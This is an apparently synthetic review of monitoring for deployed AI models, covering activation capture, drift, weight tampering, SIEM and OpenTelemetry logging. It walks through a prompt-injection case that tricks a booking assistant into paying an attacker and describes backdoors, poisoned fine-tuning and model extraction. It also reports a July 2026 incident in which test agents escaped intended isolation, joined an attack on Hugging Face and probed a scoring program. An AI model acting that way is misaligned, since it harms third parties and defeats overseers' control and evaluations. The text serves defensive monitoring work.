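# Model-layer telemetry for deployed AI systems: what to log, how to detect changes in weights or behaviour, and what it costs in money and privacy

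## What a deployed model computes and what can be recorded

Model-layer telemetry consists of records and measurements of a deployed AI model's inputs, outputs, internal states, weights and updates. A deployed model is one that has left development and answers real requests. Software engineers have collected telemetry from ordinary programs for decades, mostly response times, error counts and memory use. Those figures show whether a service is up, but they are a poor guide to whether an AI model still works properly, because its answers can get worse while remaining fluent and arriving at the usual speed. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) calls such cases silent failures, since no software error accompanies them.

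A security team may need these records to find out whether somebody has tampered with the model, while a product team may want to know whether last week's update made it worse. The relevant signals arise at different points in the computation, so this section follows one request from start to finish through a language model, the kind of AI that produces text and underlies chatbots and coding assistants.

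### The path of one request

Suppose a customer asks a travel company's booking assistant for a train to Lyon on Friday. Before the model receives the request, the company's software adds a system prompt (standing instructions from the company), the earlier turns of the conversation, and descriptions of the available tools. A log of the customer's request alone would therefore miss most of the input. A tokeniser then cuts the assembled text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The operator can record the text, the token numbers or both.

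The model turns each token number into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, a component called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network known as an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both components add their result to a running vector, the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer computes

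x′ = x + Attention(x), and then x″ = x′ + MLP(x′).

Activations are the intermediate vectors a model computes while processing a particular input. The chip soon reuses the memory that holds them, except for a set of attention vectors that the server keeps in the KV cache until the reply is finished. Anyone who wants to study the activations later has to copy them out while the model runs.

How much an operator can copy depends partly on engineering. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* by building a capture tool, DMI-Lib. An engineer inserts capture points into the model's code, and each one copies the numbers passing through it into a separate buffer on the graphics chip (GPU). The main processor empties that buffer in the background. On Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, the tool could record the tokens,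 the residual stream, the inputs and outputs of the MLPs, and most of what happens inside attention. Most capture points left the model's output identical to the last bit. Two of them, inside attention, changed it slightly at 16-bit precision because they made the GPU write out an intermediate result that it would otherwise have folded into the next operation. The tool could not record the attention scores, which show how heavily each token draws on each earlier one, because modern serving software computes them in a fused step that would need modification before anyone could read them. Operators without such a tool can record much less, since mainstream serving programs such as vLLM have, according to Yu and colleagues, concentrated on system metrics like GPU and memory use.

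After the last layer come the logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax converts them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, which the operator or the customer sets. The logarithm of pᵢ is the token's log probability. In a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 3, 2 and 0, the probabilities at T = 1 are about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. At T = 0.5 they become about 0.879, 0.119 and 0.002, so the most likely token is sampled more often even though the model has computed the same logits.

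The server then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, often after filtering out unlikely ones. Top-p sampling, for instance, keeps only the most likely tokens, stopping once their combined probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, the third token in the toy example would drop out at either temperature. Real thresholds are usually higher. Anthropic's engineering report *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives 0.99 or 0.999 as typical. An operator can record the logits, the sampling settings and the chosen token. The server adds that token to the end of the input and repeats the process, so a reply of 400 tokens takes about 400 rounds, each with its own activations and logits.

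Some of the output may be a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a function and its arguments, such as a timetable search with Lyon as the destination. The surrounding software, not the model, recognises the call, runs the search, adds the result to the input and starts the model again. The call, its arguments and its result can all be logged, and these records matter because a final reply can look fine even when the steps leading to it were faulty. Naveed and colleagues list loops, unnecessary calls and correct answers reached through unsafe actions among the problems that a log of final replies would conceal.

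### Weights and gradients

The weights are the numbers learned in training that, together with the architecture, determine what the model computes. They normally stay fixed in service, so every request uses the same ones. If the assistant appears to remember a customer, that is because the software has put notes or earlier messages back into the prompt. Unlike activations, which produce a stream of data to record, the weights are a large file that only needs checking from time to time, for example by comparing its hash (a short digital fingerprint) with the expected one.

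A gradient is the vector that says how a loss would change if each weight changed slightly, where the loss is a number that measures how bad an output was. In its simplest form, training repeats the update

w ← w − η ∇L(w),

in which w stands for the weights, ∇L(w) for the gradient and η for a small step size. Ordinary inference involves neither a loss nor an update, so the operator of a frozen model has no gradients to log. They come into existence when somebody continues the training, say by fine-tuning the booking assistant on last month's conversations. An analyst could also compute a gradient for a single stored request, but that would be an extra calculation and not a record of anything that happened in service.

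### Who can see which signal

In commercial use, one organisation rarely has access to all these signals. Anthropic, for example, offers its Claude models through its own programming interface (API) and through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, and the businesses that buy access build their own products with them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites earlier researchers' observation that developers, hosts and providers each have "only partial information". The table shows what each party can technically record, though contracts, encryption and privacy rules often limit this further.

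| Signal | Developer serving its own model | Cloud host | Business running open weights | Customer of an API | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Yes | They cross its machines; access depends on the arrangement | Yes | Its own traffic only | Replies to its own test prompts, plus any logs the operator shares |
| Tool calls | Those that pass through its service | As for prompts | Yes | Yes, for tools it runs itself | By agreement |
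| Activations | Yes, with capture software | Only if it controls the serving software | Yes, with capture software | No | Only with access to the model's internals |
| Logits | Yes | Only if it controls the serving software | Yes | At most some log probabilities, where the API offers them | As for the customer, unless the operator grants more |
| Weights | Yes | Sometimes holds the file | Yes | No | By agreement |
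| Gradients | During training | Only if it runs the training | During its own fine-tuning | No | Only from training records the operator shares |

A "yes" can come with conditions. When users complained of poor answers in August 2025, Anthropic's privacy controls limited how and when its engineers could read the conversations in question, unless users had submitted them as feedback. The business that runs open weights is in some ways the best placed of the five. It can record every signal if it does the engineering, though it knows less than the developer about how the model was made.

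### Four changes that go by the name of drift

In model monitoring, "drift" has several meanings. The older terms come from predictive systems such as credit scoring. Naveed and colleagues define feature drift as a shift in the inputs, prediction drift as a shift in the outputs, and concept drift as a change in the relation between inputs and correct outcomes. These terms are awkward for a served language model, because the operator may also have replaced or reconfigured the system. It is clearer to ask separately whether the weights, the serving configuration, the behaviour or the users' inputs have changed.

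A model's weights change when someone installs new ones. For example, the travel company might fine-tune its assistant on new booking transcripts, or an intruder might swap the weights file. This usually changes the model's behaviour, but not always visibly. An attacker can train in a backdoor, which makes the model respond in a special way to a rare trigger phrase, while leaving ordinary replies much the same.

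The serving configuration is everything else on the operator's side that affects the computation, including numerical precision, the system prompt, the routing of requests to servers and the sampling settings. A well-documented case is the one in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, which concerns the company's coding assistant. On 16 April engineers added a line to the system prompt that capped the text between tool calls at 25 words and final replies at 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. A broader set of tests, run later with individual lines of the prompt removed, included one evaluation with a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the line on 20 April. Two earlier changes had already caused complaints: a lower default for how long the model reasons, and a bug that kept deleting the record of its earlier reasoning from long-idle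 sessions. Anthropic found its API and inference layer unaffected throughout. A check of the weights would have found nothing wrong, and a customer who called the same models directly would have noticed nothing either. (One borderline case deserves mention. An operator who rounds the stored weights to fewer bits to save memory may think of it as configuration, but the numbers in the file do change.)

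A model's behaviour has changed when the same input produces a different distribution of outputs. Sampling is random, so one unusual reply proves little. Anthropic's incidents of August 2025 included a misconfiguration that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong in the reply, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. In another fault, a fast routine for picking out the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, even though the user had changed nothing. Configuration can also change without affecting behaviour. Inserting a capture point is a configuration change, but most of those that Yu and colleagues tried left the output exactly as it was.

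Finally, the inputs alone can change. If a rail strike begins, the booking assistant will receive many more questions about refunds. Its replies will grow longer, it will hand more customers to human staff, and a dashboard of outputs will show a sharp shift, even though it would have given the same kind of answer to each of those questions a month earlier. Concept drift occurs when the correct answer changes while the weights, configuration, behaviour and questions stay the same, as when the railway issues a new timetable. Despite the attention that drift gets, Naveed and colleagues found only two sources out of 94 that monitor concept drift.

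These distinctions matter most when several causes overlap. In the first of the 2025 faults, Anthropic's servers sent some Sonnet 4 requests to machines set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine traffic adjustment on 29 August raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Routing was also "sticky", so users sent to the wrong machine tended to stay there, while others saw no problem. The company's evaluations missed the fault, and its engineers had no clear way to connect the complaints to particular recent changes. A record of the configuration and server behind each reply would at least have let them sort the complaints into groups, which is a good reason to store those details with the text.

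### Where the proposals come from

Official advice to keep such records dates from April 2024 at the latest, when the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly issued *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. The guidance recommends that deployers log inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, and automate alerts. It recommends hashing each model release and monitoring the architecture and configuration settings for unauthorised changes. It also advises deployers to watch for data drift and for very frequent or repetitive inputs, either of which could indicate an attack. These recommendations are separate from the logging duties that some laws impose.

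The guidance is for organisations that run somebody else's model on their own premises or in a private cloud. It excludes those that only use a system another company operates, which is sensible because they cannot log intermediate states. The agencies do not make clear what they mean by "intermediate states". The term could mean the steps of a larger program, such as retrieved documents and tool results, which ordinary logging can record, or it could mean activations, which require capture software of the kind described above. The agencies do not specify which activations to keep or for how long. They also recommend that an API return only the minimal data a task requires, to hinder attackers who try to reconstruct private information from a model's responses. Log probabilities are an obvious candidate for removal, but removing them would make it harder for customers to check whether a model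 has changed.

By 2026 NIST was cataloguing what gets in the way. For the document published as NIST AI 800-4, Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops in 2025, with participants from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts, and on 87 papers. They sort the monitoring of deployed systems into six categories:

- functionality, or whether the system continues to work as intended
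- operational monitoring, or whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure
- human factors, which covers the quality of outputs and transparency to people
- security against attacks and misuse
- compliance with laws, standards and other rules
- large-scale impacts on human flourishing

Drift appears under functionality as a barrier that practitioners have not overcome. Detecting it requires a baseline, and workshop participants questioned whether anyone had established one and asked how far a system can stray from it before someone should act. The correct answers needed to score live outputs are often late, expensive or unavailable. One participant said that when operators intervene quickly in response to monitoring, their interventions affect the measurement of drift.

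The main barrier to operational monitoring is fragmented logging. The parts of a modern AI service run on separate machines, and someone has to combine their logs before the history of a single request makes sense. Systems of several interacting agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) are harder to monitor, because communication delays make it impossible to record the state of all the agents at the same instant. Rao and colleagues base their catalogue on participants' remarks and passages from the literature, so it is good evidence of what practitioners struggle with but weak evidence of how often each problem occurs.

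*AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (Sisodia, 2026) sorts monitoring methods into five layers. The top layer covers model internals, such as activations, which give the most faithful signal but require access to the model itself. The second covers the confidence estimates that a model produces with its answers. The third is behavioural monitoring of the model's written reasoning, tool calls and outputs, which an outside observer can do. The two lowest layers, operational intelligence and infrastructure tracing, cover the health of the service and the timing of operations on the hardware. Sisodia built the scheme around five recent papers, so it is more useful for organising the methods than as a survey of the field. None of the systems examined connects signals across layers, so an operator who sees low confidence in an answer cannot readily tell whether the question was hard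 or the GPU was short of memory.

Naveed and colleagues' review is much broader, drawing on 37 academic sources and 57 from industry and other non-academic publishers. It divides a production system into five layers: data preparation, inference, agents, serving infrastructure, and the application or business that uses the results. No source in the review covers monitoring of all five layers, and only eight cover four. The signals it catalogues include prompts and replies, written reasoning, traces of tool use and embeddings (vectors that represent an input or output), but not a model's layer-by-layer activations, weights or gradients. There is also little evidence that the catalogued methods work. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report only offline or controlled tests, and nine evaluated their monitoring in live production.

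## How it differs from network and endpoint monitoring

Suppose the travel company runs its booking assistant on two identical servers. Both carry the same volume of network traffic, run the same processes and accept logins from the same accounts at the same times. But somebody has fine-tuned the model on one of them to steer customers towards the more expensive of two trains. Would any of the company's ordinary security records differ between the two servers?

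A network monitor stores flow records, which list the addresses that exchanged data, the time and the number of bytes. An intrusion detection system also compares traffic with signatures, which are patterns from earlier attacks. Endpoint monitoring software records processes, files and logins on individual machines. Many organisations send all this to a SIEM (security information and event management system), where analysts can write rules that combine several sources, for example to flag a login from an unfamiliar country followed by a large download. The American research organisation MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. Its October release notes, MITRE's *Updates* (2026), count 106 types of data for spotting intrusions into company systems, including process creation, file access, logon sessions and network traffic flow.

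The two servers are assumed to produce the same traffic, process and login records while running. File size and memory use may not distinguish them either, because ordinary fine-tuning changes the values of the weights but not their number. The altered file's hash would differ, but endpoint software will detect this only if someone has configured it to hash that file and compare the result with an approved value.

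The history of the two machines is more useful, because the new weights must have arrived by some route. The position paper *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists several routes and the traces they leave. An intruder with stolen credentials for the model registry (the store from which servers fetch their models) can publish altered weights under the label "latest", and the server will load them at its next restart. The registry's log then contains an upload from an account other than the company's automated release system. An intruder with full control of the machine can instead edit the running program's memory, for example to add a bias to certain logits. The file's hash then stays correct, but endpoint software may record a debugging tool attaching to the process.

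If an attacker plants examples in the data that a company uses for automated fine-tuning, the company's own pipeline trains, signs and installs the bad weights, so every login, file write and deployment event is legitimate. Conventional records can show that the weights changed, and often which account changed them, but the company has to examine the model's answers to learn what it now recommends.

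### How far the contrasts hold

Zhang and colleagues say that faults in conventional software usually have explicit symptoms and well-defined signatures, while attacks on language models cause failures that are implicit and depend on context. This is partly right, but it makes conventional monitoring sound more reliable than it is.

Endpoint monitoring starts from better-defined events than model-layer monitoring does. An operating system defines what counts as a process start or a login. A model's smallest event is a token, which means almost nothing alone, and even a whole request may be too small to interpret. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user proposes a creative writing game, then asks how a fictional thief would describe an attack on a database, and finally requests a working script. An analyst who sees only one of these messages could easily misjudge it. Endpoint analysts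 also have to assemble events before they can interpret them, because intruders spread their work over many small ones. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) describes a system that records events in the core of the operating system, links them into a graph of what the attacker's processes did, and uses a language model to name the technique. Accuracy was lowest when the model received the raw records, which often didn't fit into its input.

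Signatures are less stable than the contrast suggests. An attacker can change a malicious file's hash by altering one byte, and can rent a new network address in minutes. In the opinion article *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary*, Beckwith (2026) argues that AI-assisted attacks call for detection based on behaviour, beyond the traditional indicators. Some attacks on models do leave recognisable marks, such as invisible characters or a fake end-of-document marker, and researchers have begun to write signature-like rules over activations. The main difficulty is that wording alone doesn't show whether text is malicious. "Send the itinerary to this address" is a normal request from a customer but an attack when it comes from a web page, so a monitor needs a record of where each piece of the prompt came from.

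The claim that network security has ground truth (a reliable record of which events were really attacks) is the weakest of the contrasts. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why operators so rarely used machine learning to find intrusions, despite extensive research on anomaly detection, in which a system learns a profile of normal activity and raises an alarm when something deviates from it. They compared the task with others where machine learning had done well, such as product recommendation. A learning system is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding new kinds of attack. Labelled data were scarce, and normal traffic varied so much that unusual traffic was often harmless. Errors also had worse consequences, since an analyst had to investigate each alarm, whereas a poor book recommendation does almost no harm. They used the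 term "semantic gap" for the distance between a statistical anomaly and a finding someone can act on.

All of this applies to models too. Zhang and colleagues propose flagging prompts whose embeddings lie far from those of ordinary requests, which is anomaly detection applied to text. During a rail strike, this method would flag many honest customers because they would suddenly be asking about something unusual. Because harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks in both fields, even a low false-positive rate can hide the real attacks among false alarms.

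Model-layer monitoring still differs from endpoint monitoring in that the facts may not settle whether something went wrong. When an endpoint alarm concerns a login, the investigator has to find out whether the account's owner logged in. When a model recommends an expensive train, two reviewers who have read the full conversation may disagree about whether it did anything wrong, because the answer depends on what the company wants from the model.

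Although models sample at random, an engineer with the frozen weights, the complete input and the sampling settings can rerun a request, and can repeat it a hundred times to estimate how often the bad answer occurs. Reproducing the output exactly is harder, because numerical results can depend on which other requests the server processed in the same batch, and a tool may return something different the second time. Analysts can also run a stored network capture through a detector again and get the same alarms, but re-running the intrusion itself would mean rebuilding the machines as they were. A well-logged model's behaviour may therefore be easier to replay than an intrusion.

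A more solid difference is how sensitive the records are. A flow record is useful without the content of the communication, but a record of a conversation loses most of its value without the text. Conventional logs can be sensitive too, since command lines sometimes contain passwords and logins reveal when people work. But recording whole requests brings the risk in Zhang and colleagues' example, where a travel agent's log stores a customer's card number and security code in plain text.

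### What conventional monitoring does better

Copying a model's weights doesn't change its answers or activations, so a theft may leave no trace in model-layer records. Network and endpoint records are much more likely to show evidence of it. A model with 70 billion weights stored at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, and sending that much to an unfamiliar address should stand out in network flow records unless the thief spreads the transfer over a long period. In *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, the NSA and its partner agencies recommend keeping weights in an isolated, highly restricted zone, requiring two people to authorise access, and configuring firewalls with lists of permitted connections. These controls also create events worth recording, such as a refused connection or an attempt by one person to open the weight store alone.

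A request made with a stolen but valid key also looks legitimate to the serving software, whereas login records may show an unknown device or logins from two cities too far apart for the time between them. Another reason to record outbound connections outside the model's own software is that an intruder who controls the server may be able to falsify its logs, but not necessarily those of a firewall on a different machine.

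Prompt logs are more useful than network monitoring for detecting one kind of theft, in which an attacker sends a model many thousands of carefully chosen questions and trains a cheaper model on the answers. Zhang and colleagues describe a hypothetical attacker who sends about 50,000 legal scenarios to a legal adviser's API. Network flow records would show only a customer who uses the API heavily, and the evidence of systematic copying would be in the prompts.

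### An instruction hidden in a document

Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a model will read, to make the model follow the attacker instead of its operator or user. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a page of product reviews contains a hidden claim that the user has authorised a tip to the page's creator, and an instruction to call the payment tool. Suppose the page reviews hotels, and a customer asks the booking assistant to summarise it. The assistant can take payments because it sells tickets. If the attack succeeds, the layers record roughly the following.

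| Step | Network records | Endpoint records | Model-layer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant fetches the page | A connection to the review site and the number of bytes | The usual program opens a connection | The page's address and full text, including the hidden passage |
| The model reads it | Nothing, if the model runs on the same machine | The usual program uses the GPU | The assembled prompt and the position of the page's text within it |
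| The assistant makes the payment | An encrypted connection to the usual payment provider | The usual program opens another connection under its usual account | The tool's name, the amount, the recipient and the reported result |
| The assistant answers | A reply of ordinary size | Nothing unusual | The summary, which may not mention the payment |

No program has exploited a flaw in the operating system, and every connection goes to a permitted address. Only the model-layer records contain both the attacker's hidden text and the payment request. The order of events doesn't prove that the text caused the request. To test this, an engineer could disconnect the payment tool and run the stored prompt repeatedly, with and without the hidden text. The company would also need the payment provider's records to confirm whether money moved, because the tool's reported result doesn't prove it.

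Detecting the attack in time is harder than reconstructing it afterwards. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for commands in text that should contain only data, but legitimate hotel pages also contain many commands, such as "call reception after 10 p.m." Comparing the tool call with the customer's request looks more promising here, because a customer who wants a summary has not asked to pay anyone.

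Endpoint monitoring is more useful if the agent runs on an employee's laptop and can execute commands. Endpoint software would record the programs the agent started and the files it opened, which might be enough to stop the damage. It still wouldn't record which document prompted the commands.

### Joining the records

An analyst investigating the payment would want the tool call and the network connection in one place, matched by time, machine and request number. The SIEM is the obvious place because security teams already work there. Mishra presented PromptMon, a small open-source library built for this purpose, in *Detecting unauthorized tool calls using Ollama and Splunk*, a poster at the DEF CON security conference in August 2026. PromptMon works alongside Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machines, and sends its records to Splunk, a common SIEM. According to Republic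 World's *Logging the AI*, PromptMon collects data including the prompt, the attempted tool calls, their arguments, the outputs and the time.

PromptMon can also score prompts with a classifier. According to PyPI's *PromptMon*, the documentation for the first release, from May 2026, the default settings send at most 256 tokens to the classifier and flag a prompt when its score reaches 0.6. The sample code checks the user's message, runs the agent and then sends the log. In the hotel example, the check would let the user's harmless message through, and the record of the payment would reach Splunk only after the agent had finished. The sample code also returns a refusal before the logging step, so a team that copied it unchanged would have no record of blocked attempts. Developers can fix these problems by scoring retrieved documents and logging earlier. Republic World found no public figures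 on the tool's deployment or false alarms, so its performance is unknown. Mishra leaves detection and response methods for agents to future work.

Even getting the text into a SIEM takes some effort. Splunk's guide to monitoring local models recommends Ollama's debug mode for the fullest logs, including prompts, and uses several custom scripts to turn the results into usable files. This is a small example of the fragmented logging that Rao and colleagues describe.

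Once the events are in one system, analysts need common names for them. MITRE's ATLAS, a counterpart to ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems, provides such names. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) reports that by autumn 2025 ATLAS contained 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, and covered context poisoning, tool invocation and the theft of data through tool calls. An analyst could label the hotel page as indirect prompt injection and the payment as tool invocation. If the hidden passage had asked for the passenger list by email, the analyst would add the data-theft label. The labels need a version number because the catalogue changes quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and that ATLAS now has monthly releases.

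Most published uses of ATLAS are in planning and in analysing past incidents. Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, recommends it as a shared vocabulary for threat modelling, but places it under "Assess" and not among the tools it tells clients to adopt. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) mapped attacks involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to ATLAS and looked for techniques that many of the attacks depended on, since blocking those would disrupt the most attacks.

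Work on live alerts sometimes uses ATT&CK instead. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026) uses a fixed template to turn each successful simulated attack into a SIEM rule with an ATT&CK reference. All 17 of its test attacks on language-model applications have a template, so each success produces a rule, but that rule may not catch the next attack. The ATT&CK reference can be only loosely matched to the attack. For example, the rule for tools with side effects, such as sending email, refers to ATT&CK's family of command and scripting interpreters, although an agent can send an email without using one.

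ATT&CK is a more natural choice when people use a model to attack somebody else. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) applied it to accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The study covered the 832 cases with enough detail to assess, and Anthropic concluded that ATT&CK does not fully capture what makes AI-enabled attackers dangerous (IT-Online, *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats*, 2026). The least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so a SIEM rule that ranked accounts by the number of techniques would separate them poorly. The stage of the attack at which actors used the model was more informative.

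## Recording prompts, outputs and tool calls

An analyst can search only what the software recorded at the time. Suppose a customer asks the booking assistant for a train to Lyon, and later complains that her ticket is for 16 October when she asked for 9 October. The model may have sent the wrong date to the timetable search, the search may have returned the wrong week, or the customer may have typed the 16th and forgotten.

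To answer her, the assistant called the model twice. The first call produced a request to search the timetable, and the second turned the results into a reply. A useful record of the first call could look like this:

| Field | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Request and step | Trace 7f3a, step 2, started by step 1 | Which steps belong together |
| Time | Began 14:02:11.310 UTC; first token after 0.4 s; ended after 1.2 s | The order of events, and where delays arose |
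| Model | Requested "booking-latest"; "booking-2026-09-28" answered | Whether the label pointed to a new version |
| Weights and adapter | Hashes 9c41… and b20e… | Which files the server reported loading |
| Configuration | System prompt 41; server eu-3; 16-bit precision | Whether similar complaints share a setting |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.5; top-p 0.99; seed 81723 | How to rerun the request |
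| Tokens | 2,914 in, 46 out | Cost, and unusual growth in prompts |
| Stop reason | Tool call | Whether the model finished or hit a limit |
| Safety check | Injection score 0.03; classifier version 5; threshold 0.6 | Whether the check ran, and its result |
| Retrieved documents | Fare rules 112, version 8 | What the model had in its prompt |
| Tool call | Timetable search: Lyon, 2026-10-16; six trains found; 0.3 s | What the model requested and received |
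| Text | Link to the stored prompt and output | Everything the other fields leave out |

A model's name doesn't fully identify the weights that produced an output. A label such as "latest" can point to a different version from one day to the next, and many servers add an adapter (a small set of extra weights from fine-tuning) that can change between requests. The seed starts the random number generator used to pick tokens, so a rerun with the same seed comes closer to the original output, although batching can still alter the result. The log also needs a version number for each document, or a saved copy if it came from the web, because the page may change before anyone investigates.

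A safety score means little without the classifier's version and threshold. An empty score field could mean that the classifier was off or that it crashed, and investigators will want to know which. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has proposed questions for investigations of AI incidents. They include which models took part, under what conditions, and with which safeguards active, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

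The stop reason can explain a drop in quality. In an example from the talk *Observability for LLMs* (Munaf, 2026), GPU memory ran low, fewer retrieved documents fitted into the prompt, and more replies stopped at the length limit. Complaints increased while the error rate stayed normal. An engineer with document counts and stop reasons could have found the cause without reading any conversations.

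Munaf also recommends tracing the whole workflow, not only the final model call. The trace in the talk has separate entries for building the prompt, searching the documents, reranking them, each model call, each tool call, and a final check of whether the documents support the answer. If the reranker dropped the one relevant document, the final call's prompt would not show that the search had found it.

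### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines shared names and formats for telemetry, so analysis tools don't have to translate each company's own names for these fields. In OpenTelemetry, a span records one timed operation and usually identifies the span that started it. Spans with the same trace identifier form a tree, so the customer's request would be one tree with a branch for each model call and search.

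OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI use attribute names that begin with "gen_ai". Each model call gets a span with an operation name such as "chat" or "text_completion", as the database company Greptime (2026) explains. Other attributes cover the requested model, the model that responded, sampling settings, token counts, the stop reason and tools. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* also lists attributes for an agent's identifier, name and description, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* describes spans for steps such as creating an agent.

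The provider's name in a record can be wrong, because the software that writes the span may be calling a different provider through a compatible interface. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* therefore lists the requested model, the responding model and the server address as further clues. The versions published in 2025 had no standard attribute for a hash of the weights or for an adapter, so a company that wants to record either must add its own attributes.

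Almost none of these conventions are final. OpenTelemetry labels the stability of each attribute. Its *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics* marks the responding model as "Development" and the server address, an ordinary networking attribute that the AI conventions borrow, as "Stable". According to Wang (2026), writing for the software vendor TrueFoundry, the project moved the generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and on 21 August they still had "Development" status and no official release. In May, Greptime had found no public timeline for stabilising them, but considered them a reasonable bet because the core concepts had settled. Both companies have an interest in adoption because they sell products for handling such data, but their advice seems sound if the operator stores the version of the conventions with each record.

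The version matters because old and new names coexist. Under OpenTelemetry's rules, software written for version 1.36 or earlier should keep emitting its old format unless the operator sets an environment variable to request the newest one. Version 1.37 renamed the provider attribute from "gen_ai.system" to "gen_ai.provider.name". Two services in the same company may therefore record the provider under different names, and an analyst who searches for only one will miss the other service's records.

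Under the 2025 versions, software should not record system instructions, prompts or outputs unless the operator opts in. An operator who opts in can put the text on the span itself, or store it elsewhere and put a reference on the span. Separate storage is usually better because many engineers can then see timings and token counts while only a few can open conversations. Recording the arguments and results of tool calls is also optional, so a company that uses the standard software with its default settings will have a record of the Lyon search without the date.

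### Three levels of recording

The lightest level keeps only metadata. Munaf's suggested defaults are token counts, the model's identity, the prompt version, document identifiers and the stop reason. With these, the travel company can find out which version served the customer, whether other customers with the same version complained, and whether the timetable search returned without an error. It cannot find out whether the model searched for the date she asked for, because successful searches for the 16th and the 9th produce the same metadata.

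The next level adds the text after software has replaced sensitive details with placeholders. An instruction hidden in a hotel page would often survive this redaction because it consists mostly of ordinary words. In the Lyon case, the value of the redacted text depends on how the software labels dates. If it replaces every date with "[DATE]", the customer's message and the search will appear to match. If it numbers each distinct date, the analyst will see "[DATE_1]" in the message and "[DATE_2]" in the search, and can locate the error without learning when she travelled.

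Recording full content settles the question directly and makes the reruns described earlier possible. The drawbacks are the storage it needs and, above all, the risk to privacy, which later sections discuss.

Munaf proposes sampling as well as redaction for detailed debugging. Sampling works well for estimating how often something happens across all traffic, but badly for investigating a single complaint. If a company keeps the full text of a random 1% of requests, there is a 99% chance that it didn't keep the request a customer is complaining about. It could instead keep the full text whenever a tool call spends money or changes a booking, since those are the requests people are most likely to dispute.

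### Reconstructing the July 2026 incident

The Lyon request involves two model calls and one search, but an agent may make thousands of calls over several days, and its work can continue in a new session with a different identifier. Agents can also influence one another through a shared file or database, so the cause of one agent's action may be recorded in another agent's log. When an agent sends an email or changes an account, the effect occurs on someone else's machine.

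All these difficulties arose in an incident at OpenAI. In July 2026 it was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software vulnerabilities, with some of its usual safeguards off. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared store of software packages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Although this was an internal evaluation and not a customer service, it produced the same kinds of records discussed here, including text, reasoning, tool calls and results.

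OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) both appeared on 26 August. For the METR investigation, two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's run, and a copy of the message store that contained more than 70,000 messages and files.

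METR matched messages to the agents that wrote and read them, so it could follow a project as it passed between agents. In one case, no single transcript showed the whole project. On 9 July, an agent proposed an experiment on the test's scoring program. A second agent took up the idea and assigned others to it, and an agent recruited on 11 July finally obtained a result.

The investigators also used the message store to measure what was missing from the transcripts, which they could not have done without a second, independently kept record. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one, finding the exact action for 93 and the likely agent for six more. From this METR estimated that its transcripts covered slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI estimated that an earlier set of about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching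 for signs of the intrusion, had covered only about 30%.

Missing timestamps caused a lot of extra work. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no time for each action, which would have added a few bytes per action. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct those times within its limits of time and computing, so METR estimated them. It found moments when an agent had seen a clock, for example by running a command that prints the date, and interpolated between them. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 tool calls so that METR could check the method. The estimates were quite accurate in most cases, but one event still appeared to have taken place before the message board existed, which METR thinks is an error.

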